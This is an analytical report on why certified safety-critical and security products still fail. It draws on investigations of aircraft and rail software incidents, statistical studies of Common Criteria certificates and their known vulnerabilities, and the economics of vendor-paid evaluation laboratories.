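#### What Airbus had checked

The software was graded Level 1 under the DO-178A standard, the highest grade at the time, and Airbus developed later revisions to Level A. The ATSB found that the computers had worked as designed. Airbus had written the functional requirements in a formal graphical language, partly to prevent mistakes in turning them into code, but this could not protect against a mistake in the requirements themselves.

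Airbus introduced the 1.2-second rule to correct an earlier problem. It had first reused the algorithm of the smaller A320, but a test flight in December 1991 showed that this algorithm could reject sensor 1 when sensor 1 was right. The redesigned algorithm had to behave acceptably if one sensor "ran away", meaning that its value rose or fell steadily. The requirements that Airbus described to the investigators did not mention repeated spikes.

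Airbus reviewed, simulated and tested the new version. Its safety assessment of the flight control system, more than 2,000 pages long, included a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, which is almost exactly what later happened. Airbus identified only one possible cause, two sensor units failing together, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. The sensor manufacturer's list of possible faults did not include repeated, undetected spikes, and Airbus had never seen them in service.

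This was mainly a specification gap, but the checking was also incomplete. The ATSB believes engineers would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically tried every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially when it switched modes. Doing this for a whole flight control system would be a huge task, but it was realistic for a small change like this one. The regulator was unlikely to catch the problem because it normally saw only the final design and would not have looked closely at such a change.

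The ATSB advised manufacturers to make these checks and to assume that sensors can produce patterns of false data that nobody has seen before. It also found very little research on how safety analysts work and called for more. Within days, Airbus told crews how to switch off a faulty unit. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the unit in 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

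### The Cambrian line

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales receive their speed limits by radio from a control centre in Machynlleth, and there are no speed signs beside the track. Late on 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted itself. It did this 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen.

The signalling computer kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but it lost the temporary ones. A second system, GEST, was supposed to resend them. Signallers then checked the restrictions on the GEST screen against a printed list before letting trains run. That night the screen showed every restriction in green, so they resumed service, although the signalling computer had received none of them.

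The next morning, three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was there to give people at a level crossing enough time to see an approaching train. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault.

#### A check that depended on what it was checking

The signalling computer was designed to SIL 4, but GEST only to SIL 2. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, meant the signallers' check to make up the difference. This could work only if the screen got its information independently of the process that sent the restrictions. But one part of the GEST program, the "Operation thread", handled both. When it stopped, GEST sent no restrictions and the screen kept showing the old ones.

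RAIB found that nobody had written down the need for two independent paths. Engineers in France prepared the software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that safety depended on keeping the paths separate. The documents did contain a broader safety requirement that the screen must always agree with the data received from the signalling computer. The product violated that requirement, and the test assigned to it did not check what would happen if part of the software failed. The Cambrian failure was therefore both a gap in the detailed design specification and a weakness in the evaluation of the broader requirement.

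Several organisations had a chance to notice the danger. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, raised an objection in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French high-speed line's version of GEST, on which the Cambrian version was based. Ansaldo replied with a review by the French railway SNCF, and the assessor closed the objection. But the French project was unfinished. Its engineers later moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory for convenience, unknowingly removing the danger there, while the Cambrian system kept the old arrangement.

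Network Rail, the customer, also reviewed the documents and missed the gap. RAIB thinks Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine them rigorously. The body that certified the system against European rules did not have to examine GEST in detail, because those rules did not cover it.

Staff deleted the GEST database and overwrote its event log while restoring the service, so RAIB could conclude only that a corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. RAIB's slides *Investigating Software Failures* add that the supplier had to do all the testing, in a laboratory. The missing separation is still well established, because stopping the thread in the laboratory reproduced the failure.

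RAIB made five recommendations. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for buying safety-critical software, share lessons from failures more widely, and preserve data for future investigations. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo STS, should review its safety processes and provide a technical solution that met SIL 4. In letters from the rail regulator, Stewart (2023) reported that the purchasing recommendation was closed in March 2023, and Stewart (2024) reported that the recommendation for a technical solution was closed a year later, after the signalling computer had been given memory that survives a restart.

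### The Tsuen Wan line collision

Two trains collided near Hong Kong's Central station on 18 March 2019 while the metro operator, MTR, was testing a new signalling system at night. The trains carried no passengers, and both drivers left hospital the same day. This case is weaker evidence about certification than the other two because the system had not yet entered service. The contract required compliance with the European standards for safety-critical rail software, but the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the government's railway regulator, EMSD, does not state a safety integrity level.

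Most signalling systems of this kind have a main computer and a backup that holds the same data at all times. MTR had asked for a third computer. To stop a fault in the first two from spreading to it, the designers had it copy only some of their data. When it took over, it was supposed to rebuild the rest, including the "conflict zones", where the paths of two trains cross.

The drill that night simulated the failure of the first two computers while 34 trains were on the line. The third took over, but a programming error made during a software change in July 2017 kept it from rebuilding the conflict zones. It therefore treated the crossover outside Central as ordinary track and let one train enter the station while another was leaving. The entering train hit the side of the departing train at 19 km/h.

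EMSD calls the cause a programming error, but a gap in the design documents helps explain why nobody found it. They listed some of the data that the third computer would not copy but left out the conflict zones, so the testers had no written requirement to check. Neither the factory tests nor the site tests fully covered conflicting routes after a switch to the third computer. Such a test would very probably have exposed the error, since EMSD's simulations with the same software reproduced the collision.

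The independent safety assessor, Arthur D. Little, had warned MTR in October 2018 of weaknesses that could lead to an unsafe incident. In February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, it said it did not believe the system fully met the standards and that the likelihood of unsafe incidents was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor had been asked to decide whether the system was safe for passengers, but not whether it was safe enough to test with trains. One of EMSD's consultants found that staff had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drill.

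The assessor missed the particular error but correctly judged that the development process was likely to leave errors of this kind. The project continued to run trains, so it would be unfair to blame only the evaluation.

Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that MTR's own panel blamed the contractor, Thales, for three mistakes in the software change, while the government criticised MTR for relying too much on Thales. MTR promised to extend the assessor's role to train tests, improve its simulator and set up a joint safety committee for testing. EMSD endorsed the panel's recommendations and said train tests could resume only after it confirmed the system was safe.

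### A counter that ran out after 248 days

The Boeing 787 is a simpler example of wrong code. The US aviation regulator warned airlines in an order (FAA, 2015) that a 787 left switched on for 248 days could lose all alternating-current power, which could lead to loss of control of the aircraft. A counter in the software of the generator control units would overflow, and the units would shut down into a "failsafe" mode.

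The number of days suggests that a counter reached its limit. A common type of counter can go up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If it counts hundredths of a second, it reaches that limit after 248.6 days. This is an inference, because the FAA did not publish the details of the counter.

A counter in the Boeing 787's software could stop all of the aircraft's generators, violating an obvious requirement. Having four units gave no protection because all four would shut down at the same time, according to the FAA notice quoted by IndustryWeek. Boeing found the problem in a laboratory test, as HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic* reports. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the power off at regular intervals, and its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software. The FAA's summaries of the two orders do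 not give the software's assurance level.

### Wrong requirements or wrong code

| Case | Assurance level | Error in the code | Gap in the written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Level 1, later Level A | None found | Repeated spikes from one sensor unit |
| Cambrian line | SIL 4 for the signalling computer, SIL 2 for GEST | No protection against corrupted data | Independent paths for sending and displaying restrictions |
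| Tsuen Wan line | Not stated; still in testing | Conflict zones not rebuilt | Conflict zones missing from the list of data not copied |
| Boeing 787 | Not stated | Counter overflow | None known |

The ATSB reports "widespread agreement" among engineers that software-related accidents usually come from wrong requirements, and cites work by the software safety researchers Robyn Lutz and Nancy Leveson. In aerospace, the typical problem is an incomplete requirement, especially about how systems interact or what the software should do in an unusual state. The Qantas 72 accident and the Cambrian line incident both fit this description.

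There is good reason to expect this pattern, because testers derive their tests from the requirements. They therefore tend to catch code that departs from a requirement and miss situations that the requirements leave out. The Tsuen Wan error is an exception because it was an ordinary coding mistake, but it went undetected in an area that the documents did not cover.

But the belief rests on less data than its popularity suggests. The ATSB says that nobody has systematically evaluated how software design problems contribute to failures of aircraft flight control, and four well-known cases are too few to estimate what percentage of failures come from missing requirements. The classification is also partly a matter of choice. In hindsight, almost any failure can be described as a missing requirement, but the same failure counts as a fault in the product if the specification includes a general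 requirement such as "the screen must show the true restrictions". The investigations support the more modest conclusion that missing requirements can defeat the most demanding assurance processes, partly by leaving gaps in the tests.

### How long the systems ran without such failures

Airbus A330 and A340 aircraft flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and the end of 2009, and Qantas 72 was the only flight on which false data from one sensor unit caused a pitch-down. The sensor model ran for 128 million hours and produced false data spikes of this kind on three occasions. The ATSB found no evidence that flight control systems in general had fallen short of appropriate safety levels. Airbus points out that modern aircraft with complex software have fewer accidents than earlier generations did.

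The ATSB classed the pitch-down as "hazardous" rather than catastrophic because it was very unlikely to destroy the aircraft. Regulators tolerate a hazardous failure up to once in 10 million flight hours, so one event in 28 million was within the limit. But a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and at the 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as one in 6 million hours.

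It fits less well with the safety assessment's figure of less than one in a billion per hour. At exactly that rate, the chance of even one such event in 28 million hours would be about 3%. An unlikely event does not by itself prove the figure wrong, since people investigate only the failures that happen. But this discrepancy is known to have arisen because the calculation covered two units failing together and left out the sequence that occurred.

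Failure rates this low are hard to confirm from operating experience. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without one, roughly a hundred times the Airbus record.

The Cambrian system had run for about six and a half years, or 57,000 hours, when it lost the speed restrictions. At 10 to 12 restarts a year, it had probably restarted at least 60 times without this failure. That record is respectable for ordinary software but far short of SIL 4. If the failure rate had been one per billion hours, the chance of this failure occurring in that time would have been about 1 in 17,000. RAIB also concluded that the design had not achieved the intended level.

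Experience with a product also counts for less once the product changes. The Hong Kong system was built around core software that already had a safety certificate, and one of EMSD's consultants found that the people in charge had placed unfounded trust in it. The third computer was new, and the drill on the night of the collision, the ninth in the series, was the first to simulate the failure of the other two.

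## What the certificate records show in aggregate

ROCA, EUCLEAK and the Qantas accident are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often certified products fail. Measuring that requires a count across all certificates. An earlier study covered only EAL4+ products and matched flaws to certificates by hand. Janovsky and colleagues automated the matching with their sec-certs tool and included every certificate on the official Common Criteria portal, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived.

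### Matching certificates to known flaws

The researchers took their data on flaws from the National Vulnerability Database, in which the US agency NIST records publicly reported vulnerabilities and the product versions they affect. Certificates are hard to match to database entries because the two name the same product differently. A certificate's title may be a full line long, with options and build numbers, while the database gives a vendor, a short product name and a version.

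For each certificate, the tool discarded database entries from other vendors and those whose version number did not fit the one in the title. It also ignored product names of fewer than four characters, which turn up by chance in many titles. It then measured how closely each remaining entry resembled the title, accepted the close matches, and assigned every flaw listed for them to the certificate.

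Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of the matches correct. This figure does not measure how many matches the tool missed. The tool found a database entry for only 684 certificates, 13% of the total.

Of these, 362 had at least one known vulnerability: 88 active certificates (5% of all active ones) and 274 archived ones (7%). The others may have known flaws too. For most of them the tool found no database entry, which may mean that the product is sound, that nobody has studied it, that nobody reported its flaws to the database, or that the names did not match. Among the 684 certificates with an entry, 53% had a vulnerability. That is probably too high as a general estimate, because a product often enters the database when someone reports a flaw in it.

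Researchers or vendors disclosed 59% of the vulnerabilities after the product's certification. Popular products attract reports for years, so this share doesn't measure how well the evaluators worked. The other 41% were disclosed before certification, and even the lowest assurance level requires a search for publicly known flaws. The evaluators did not necessarily miss these vulnerabilities, because the vendor may have patched the certified version. The public documents seldom mention which patches that version contains.

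The mistakes were of common types. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, accounted for 892 of the 3,114 vulnerabilities. Failures to check input (487) and leaks of sensitive information (349) were the next most common. The eight most common types in a separate study of open-source software were all among the fifteen most common here, so certification does not seem to remove any particular kind of programming error. Certified products could still have fewer errors, because the comparison covers only the mix of types.

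The tool also counts flaws in parts of the product outside the target of evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. The tool would count a flaw in the camera's network interface against the certificate, although the laboratory had probably never tested that interface. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that buyers also expect the certificate to cover the whole product. Because the tool counts both kinds of flaw together, nobody can tell from the totals how many were outside the evaluation's scope and how many reflect weaknesses in the evaluation. Patel makes a related criticism that outsiders who study certification analyse only the documents and money that go in and the certificate that comes out.

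### Assurance level, number of flaws and severity

Janovsky and colleagues then asked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder vulnerabilities during the life of their certificates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the products twice, for example by assurance level and by number of vulnerabilities, and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

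| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Handling of flaws after release | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's EAL has almost no relation to the number of its known vulnerabilities. In a sample of nearly 3,000 certificates, the correlation was −0.02, which could easily arise by chance. The relation to severity is clearer, as flaws found in products certified at higher levels tended to be less serious. This relationship is moderate, although Janovsky and colleagues call it strong. Based on the squared coefficients, the EAL accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking, and AVA_VAN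 for about 12%.

The evidence on severity is also weaker than a sample of 3,000 would suggest. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one flaw, and the published significance values imply that these figures are based on about 200 certificates. Some of those certificates probably cover successive versions of the same product that share the same flaws.

Even a firm correlation would not show that evaluation makes products safer. Vendors choose their own level, and a company with a small, well-engineered product can reach a high level more easily. Such a product's flaws might have been mild even without evaluation. Severity scores also depend on how attackers can reach the product, since flaws that require physical access score lower.

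The table gives two more reasons for caution. Configuration management, which covers how completely the vendor tracks versions of its code and documents, has the largest correlation with severity. This tracking is unlikely to prevent serious flaws better than a search for vulnerabilities does. More likely, it is a sign of a careful vendor or rises with the other requirements from one EAL to the next. Handling flaws after release is the only requirement in the table with positive correlations. Promising to accept reports and fix problems is unlikely to make a product worse, but vendors who make that promise may well publish more of their flaws.

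Differences in reporting could equally hide a benefit of evaluation. The number of known flaws depends on a product's size and how many people examine it, so the figure of −0.02 does not prove that higher assurance levels are useless.

### The missing smartcards

The largest gap in these results is in the products with the highest grades. Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards and their chips out of the correlations because the tool had linked only two distinct vulnerabilities to that category. It linked ROCA to 16 certificates and the flaw in the chip of Google's Titan token to 7.

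Smartcards make up about a third of all Common Criteria certificates, and 97% of smartcard certificates are at EAL4 or above. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smartcards account for 72% of active certificates at those levels. The correlations therefore describe mainly firewalls, operating systems, printers and databases, few of which are certified near the top of the scale.

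The full number of vulnerabilities must be higher than two. Janovsky and colleagues point out that the smartcard industry does not report flaws mainly through the database. The automatic matching can also miss flaws that are in the database, as it did with Minerva, which affected a certified card. The entry for ROCA at first named TPMs, listed mostly laptops as affected products, and omitted the far more numerous smartcards that used the same library.

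The sec-certs dataset listed 6,788 certificates on 24 August 2026, about a quarter more than the 5,356 that the study collected. A larger dataset does not solve the problem with smartcards as long as their flaws are not recorded in the database.

### What is known about EAL6 and EAL7 products

Products at the top two levels are more common than in 2010, when only three had reached EAL6 or above. The Spanish laboratory jtsec counts new certificates every year from the official portal and the national authorities' websites. Its *CC Statistics 2024* reports that 49 of the 382 products newly certified in 2024 were at EAL6 and one was at EAL7. From 2020 to 2024, six certifications were at EAL7 and 9%, or roughly 175, were at EAL6. These are certifications rather than separate designs, and a manufacturer may have the same chip certified several times.

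The EAL6 products are mostly security chips from companies such as Samsung, STMicroelectronics and Infineon, although NXP has had a complete card operating system certified at EAL6+. The Common Criteria Portal's official list of June 2024, *Certified Products*, includes two data diodes at EAL7. These devices let data pass between two networks in one direction only. The Netherlands certified one of them, from the Dutch company Fox-IT, at EAL7+ in 2023. Singapore had certified the same two versions at EAL4+ in 2020. The levels can differ because they describe how thoroughly a product was examined. The other diode is from Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, which has since announced its recertification at EAL7+. TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated it and BSI approved the result, as they did for most of Infineon's chips.

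At least two serious flaws, ROCA and EUCLEAK, are publicly known in products certified at EAL6. Both were in Infineon's cryptographic libraries and affected many certificates. Good engineering may partly explain why so few flaws are known at a level with so many certificates, but ROCA went unnoticed for at least five years and EUCLEAK for about fourteen. In 2016, both flaws were already in certified chips and neither was publicly known.

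Such flaws are also hard to find because researchers cannot read the code on these chips and have to work out what it does from the outside, as they did with ROCA and EUCLEAK. Since so few people can examine these products, a short list of known flaws is weak evidence that few exist.

There are so few EAL7 products that even a spotless record would be weak evidence. About 7% of all certificates in the sec-certs study had a known vulnerability. If EAL7 products were no better than that average, six of them would all have clean records about two times in three. With six products and no known flaws, the true rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. A good record for data diodes would also not show that EAL7 would have the same effect on more complicated products, because a diode has a much simpler job than a chip that must generate keys, sign messages and resist physical probing.

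### How a flaw in one chip spreads

Many certified cards contain the same certified chips, so a count of distinct flaws understates the damage one flaw can do. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues traced these connections by searching the public documents of 5,394 certified products for the certificate numbers of other products. They found 2,712 references.

A reference to an older product's certificate can mean that the new product contains the older one or replaces it. To tell these apart, two researchers labelled 400 references after reading the documents behind them. They trained a program on half of the labels and tested it on the other half, where it scored 0.89 out of 1. The program then sorted the remaining references. About 62% of smartcards reuse a certified component, compared with less than 3% of products unrelated to smartcards.

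The Infineon M7794 A2 chip had the most dependents, with 77 products relying on it directly or through an intermediate product. Its certificate covered version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, which contained the ROCA flaw. In November 2023, the ten most widely used products, all chips, were the basis of 23% of smartcards with a valid certificate. *Enhancing Transparency* (Matyas, 2024) gives 16% for a slightly larger dataset, and the group (Janovsky and colleagues) repeated that figure in a talk in March 2026. By either figure, a serious flaw in a few chips would affect a large part of the market.

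Products with a higher EAL also tended to have more dependents, with a rank correlation of 0.23. This makes sense because a card maker who wants a high grade needs a chip that already has one. A mistake in a highly rated chip therefore tends to affect more products than a mistake in a lower-rated one.

Janovsky and colleagues examined 15 groups of connected products to estimate how far a flaw would spread. In each group, they took the product with the most dependents and read the documents to see whether the others contained it. On average, about 70% did. The estimate leaves out the largest group, whose 707 products were too many to check by hand.

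The 70% is better read as the share of dependents that someone would have to check than as the share that would be vulnerable, because a card can contain a chip without using the faulty function. For example, the card's manufacturer may write its own cryptographic library.

In Germany and the Netherlands, the oldest certificate behind a composite product needs a fresh evaluation every 18 months, which should limit how long such a flaw persists. Janovsky and colleagues found that only 1% of the Dutch references exceeded this limit, but 23% of the German ones did, though some reassessments may have taken place without being published. Even a timely evaluation helps only if it re-examines the faulty part, and BSI recertified the ROCA chip repeatedly before the flaw became known.

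### The notice that did not alert Estonia

The months before ROCA became public show why these connections matter. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider whose cards had the flaw sent an incident report to all EU member states. The report named two products, CardOS V5.0 and CardOS V5.3, and mentioned a "weakness in asymmetric crypto library" that affected RSA signatures. It named the company that assembled the card platform, but not Infineon, which made the chip.

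Estonia's identity cards used neither product. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the government did not learn that its cards had the problem until the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote with them.

The researchers tested whether the public certificates could have given an earlier warning. They looked up the certificates of the two CardOS products and followed the references to the underlying chips. Both led to versions of Infineon's M7892 with RSA library 1.02.013, which matched the description in the notice. More than a hundred other certificates referred to these chips, but the Estonian card's certificate did not, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same library.

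The search succeeded only when the researchers restarted it from every chip that contained the library, which required someone to realise that the library, not the chip, was the common factor. An automatic search would have missed Estonia, but an expert with the notice and the tool could have found it in June. Janovsky and colleagues concede that such a search is easier for people who already know the answer.

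The certificates also help explain Minerva. The vulnerable card's certificate refers to a separately certified cryptographic library from the chip maker Atmel. That library's security target describes two sets of elliptic-curve functions, a secure set and a fast set without side-channel protection. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. If so, the library worked as certified, and the error was in how the card used it. The card's evaluators were supposed to check for this kind of error, so Minerva looks more like a weakness in the evaluation than a limit of its scope.

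### What happened after certification

Vendors can make small changes to a certified product without a new evaluation. They explain the changes in a confidential impact analysis, and the certification body publishes a short maintenance report.

These reports could show how vendors deal with flaws in certified products, but few exist. Only about 30 certificates had a maintenance update after a flaw was disclosed, according to comments in *Vulnerability analysis*, the sec-certs code behind the study. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that discussed vulnerabilities and found three causes for concern.

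In one case, a vulnerable feature was off by default, and the vendor changed the user guidance so that customers would leave it off. The feature apparently remained in the product, and its safety depended on customers following the guidance.

Another vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product received its certificate. If they were in the part the laboratory examined, the laboratory should have found them by searching the public database. It may have found them and judged that nobody could exploit them in the certified configuration, but then it is unclear why the vendor later fixed them.

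Several other updates dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the target of evaluation and referred to the impact analysis for the reasons. Such a dismissal can be correct, but a customer cannot check it and still owns a product with the flaw.

Janovsky and colleagues found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by obtaining a certificate with a narrower scope, as happened with one of the Infineon chips affected by EUCLEAK. The researchers accept that this can be reasonable if the faulty part cannot be updated. In another case, four certificates were archived together after a vulnerability was discovered, and the vendors reused the old evaluation results to obtain new certificates quickly. The certificate for a passport application certified after that still listed the archived components, but the application's security target no longer mentioned them.

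## What evaluators and economists say about why flaws get through

Certificate records show which products passed and which later turned out to be flawed, but not what happened in the laboratory. Patel, who tested network and server products at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, sorts recurring evaluation problems into nine classes. Several, such as badly written documents, mainly cause delay and expense. Four help explain how a certified product can still contain a serious flaw: the vendor drew the boundary of the evaluation too narrowly, the evaluators did the least testing on the parts that were hardest to test, their search for vulnerabilities was limited, or the product changed after the evaluation.

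Patel writes from experience at one laboratory under the US scheme and does not estimate how often any of these problems occurs. Network devices get a much shallower vulnerability analysis than the chips in passports, so Patel's account applies only partly to products at EAL6.

### Where evaluators look least

Companies often decide what an evaluation will cover before considering the technical questions. According to Patel, marketing staff may want the certificate to cover as much as possible, while a consultant may aim for the smallest claim that can pass. The smaller claim is easier to evaluate, but it can leave out the functions customers rely on most.

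*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant module that banks used to protect their most valuable keys. It had temperature sensors, X-ray detectors and several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, and it reached level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140. But the laboratory evaluated only the hardware and core software, not the banking software on top, which was supposed to stop any single employee from extracting a key.

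The banking software handled 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying them all, and 112-bit keys, which were too long to find that way. A 112-bit key consisted of two 56-bit halves. The module encrypted data with the left half, decrypted the result with the right half, and encrypted it again with the left. When the halves were identical, the first two steps cancelled out and left a single encryption with a 56-bit key, which kept the module compatible with older equipment.

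The software blocked the export of a long key encrypted under a short one, but it did not tie the two halves of a long key together. An attacker could have the module generate two short keys, find both by trial, and join them into a long key with two different halves. The module accepted this as a proper long key and exported the bank's other keys encrypted under it. The attacker knew both halves, so could decrypt all the exported keys. The attack required two searches of 2^56 possibilities instead of one search of 2^112, and took two days in 2001. The flaw was outside the scope of the certification, and Anderson and Fuloria add in *Certification and Evaluation* that most of IBM's customers did not know about that limit.

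Even inside the boundary, evaluators do not test everything equally well. For example, a network device may both accept and start connections. When it accepts a connection, the evaluator can vary one setting at a time from their own computer. When it starts one, the evaluator depends on the commands available on the device. Patel recalls sometimes having to copy the test tools onto it. The certificate records a pass in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell which functions the laboratory tested thoroughly.

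Safeguards against breakdowns are also hard to test, because the evaluator has to cause the breakdown. A vendor may claim that a device stops if its source of random numbers fails, but the evaluator often cannot trigger that failure from outside the device. The vendor then supplies a modified version for the test, so the evaluator examines something slightly different from the product on sale.

The US scheme also tests requirements one at a time. A device may correctly reject a revoked certificate and resume an interrupted session, but no prescribed test checks whether it resumes a session with someone whose certificate was revoked in the meantime. The Qantas flight control software failed in a similar way when a second false reading coincided with a change of mode.

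Vulnerability analysis is meant to catch what the prescribed tests miss. Under the US profiles, evaluators search public sources for known flaws, test those that might apply, and assume an attacker with only basic attack potential. If the vendor does not disclose that the product contains an old encryption library, evaluators may never look up that library's flaws. The methodology can require evaluators to search, form hypotheses and test them, but it cannot prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, so the result depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time left. Patel acknowledges having less direct experience of this work than of the other classes.

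Evaluators analyze products more deeply at higher assurance levels, but they still missed ROCA and EUCLEAK. Patel cites ROCA as an example of new cryptanalysis that no limited examination can anticipate. This is only partly right, because long division would have revealed the bias in the primes.

When a vendor releases the first security patch for a certified product, customers must either install it and leave the certified version or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Vendors release patches faster than the official process can extend certificates to them. Customers also change settings, for instance by enabling an old cipher for one outdated machine, and get no warning that the certificate no longer applies. These problems matter most for software that changes often.

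### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

In 2009, Anderson and Fuloria explained certification with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. In this example, a town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are faulty and worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. If buyers offer the average of $1,500, the owners of reliable cars refuse to sell. Almost all the cars left are faulty, and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers of security products can't see the quality of what they are buying either.

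A certificate can solve this problem only if it costs less to certify good products than bad ones. Suppose a certified car sells for $2,000 and an uncertified one for $1,000. If a reliable car passes inspection for $200 but a faulty one first needs $1,200 of repairs, only the owners of reliable cars will buy the certificate. If a lenient inspector passes any car for $200, every owner will buy the certificate, and buyers can't use it to tell reliable cars from faulty ones.

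Security laboratories have a reason to be lenient because vendors choose and pay them. Murdoch and colleagues argue that a vendor with a free choice will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. They report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. The original plan, recommended in 1970 by an American task force under Willis Ware, was for experts to inspect a system on behalf of the agency responsible for operating it. Under the Orange Book, the US standard that preceded the Common Criteria, government engineers did the evaluations.

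Government bodies license the laboratories and review their reports to keep them from competing by lowering their standards. However, Anderson and Fuloria in 2009 and Murdoch and colleagues in 2012 knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, even after flaws were found in products it had passed.

A dispute in the late 1990s suggests why authorities hesitate. France proposed standards for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, but Britain and Germany considered the standards insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could object only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, so it let the matter drop.

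These examples show that the incentive exists, but not how many flaws get through because of it. Neither paper compares the flaws that strict and lenient laboratories miss. In the Infineon cases, the company does not appear to have shopped around for a lenient laboratory, since it used the same one for all the evaluations of the library that contained the EUCLEAK flaw. A laboratory may still be reluctant to upset a regular customer, but there is no evidence that this happened.

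Government evaluation had serious drawbacks too. An Orange Book evaluation often took two or three years, and a vendor needed a government sponsor to begin one, so certified products always lagged behind the rest of the market. Commercial laboratories were supposed to make certification cheaper and more widely available, and they seem to have done so, judging by the number of certified smart cards.

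### Card terminals tapped with a paperclip

In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson showed in *Thinking Inside the Box* how two of the most common card terminals in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, let criminals steal PINs. The researchers had bought the terminals online for less than $20 each.

British bank cards had a chip and a magnetic strip. During a payment, the chip sent the terminal a copy of the data on the strip, and the terminal sent the customer's PIN to the chip for checking. The banks had chosen cheaper cards that did not support encrypting the PIN, which saved them perhaps a dollar on each of 70 million accounts. The card details and the PIN therefore passed unencrypted over the same wire. A criminal who tapped the wire could copy the magnetic strip and withdraw cash at machines that still accepted magnetic strips.

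The Ingenico terminal had a switch to detect opening and a wire mesh to detect drilling, but it had a compartment at the back for optional extra cards. From there, a bent paperclip pushed through a hole in the plastic could reach a contact that carried the customer's card data. For the Dione terminal, the researchers drilled a hole 0.8 millimetres wide and inserted a needle. They repeated the Ingenico attack on a terminal from a London shop for a BBC programme and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

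Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules required a terminal to meet one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a bug had to be detectable, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. Neither terminal met any of them. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson estimate in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that an attacker would need the paperclip, a couple of hundred pounds' worth of recording equipment and some experience of digital design.

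The evaluation weakness here is unusually clear because the written requirement forbade exactly what the researchers did. An insider told them that the parts met or exceeded good industry practice, but that their designers had no guidance on how the parts fitted into the security of the whole. The terminals protected the banks' keys well but left the customers' data exposed.

The specification was probably flawed too. Drimer and colleagues describe a second attack, in which a criminal inserts a thin circuit board into the card slot, between the card and the terminal's contacts. They did not build the board, but they doubt that any small, cheap terminal could prevent the attack. If they are right, the rules required laboratories to confirm protection that no manufacturer could provide in such a terminal.

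#### How the authorities responded

The researchers informed the companies and authorities in November 2007. APACS, the British banks' trade association, which had approved the Ingenico terminal, replied that the attack was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It kept the terminals in use and refused to name the laboratory. Visa did not respond.

GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Britain's Common Criteria certification, had never dealt with the terminal. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no certification body had reviewed the work. APACS called the terminal "Common Criteria Evaluated", and GCHQ objected only to false uses of the word "certified". Since APACS kept the laboratory's name secret, the licensing authority could not discipline it.

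Patel treats the terminal as the standard example of a shallow vulnerability analysis. The case is weaker evidence about full Common Criteria certification, because no public authority reviewed the evaluation. But it shows how badly a vendor-funded evaluation can turn out when nobody outside the industry checks it.

It also illustrates what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Shops bought terminals from a list the banks had approved, while cardholders depended on those terminals for protection. When money disappeared, banks often accused the customer of carelessness or fraud. Murdoch and colleagues write that banks asked courts to rely on the certification of their systems but frequently withheld the certification reports, so customers could not have an expert examine them.

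### What the schemes can say in their defence

The schemes can reply that a certificate covers only the stated requirements, and that nobody involved promises a product without vulnerabilities. On this view, ROCA did not contradict the certification, because BSI had declined to rate the strength of the cryptography.

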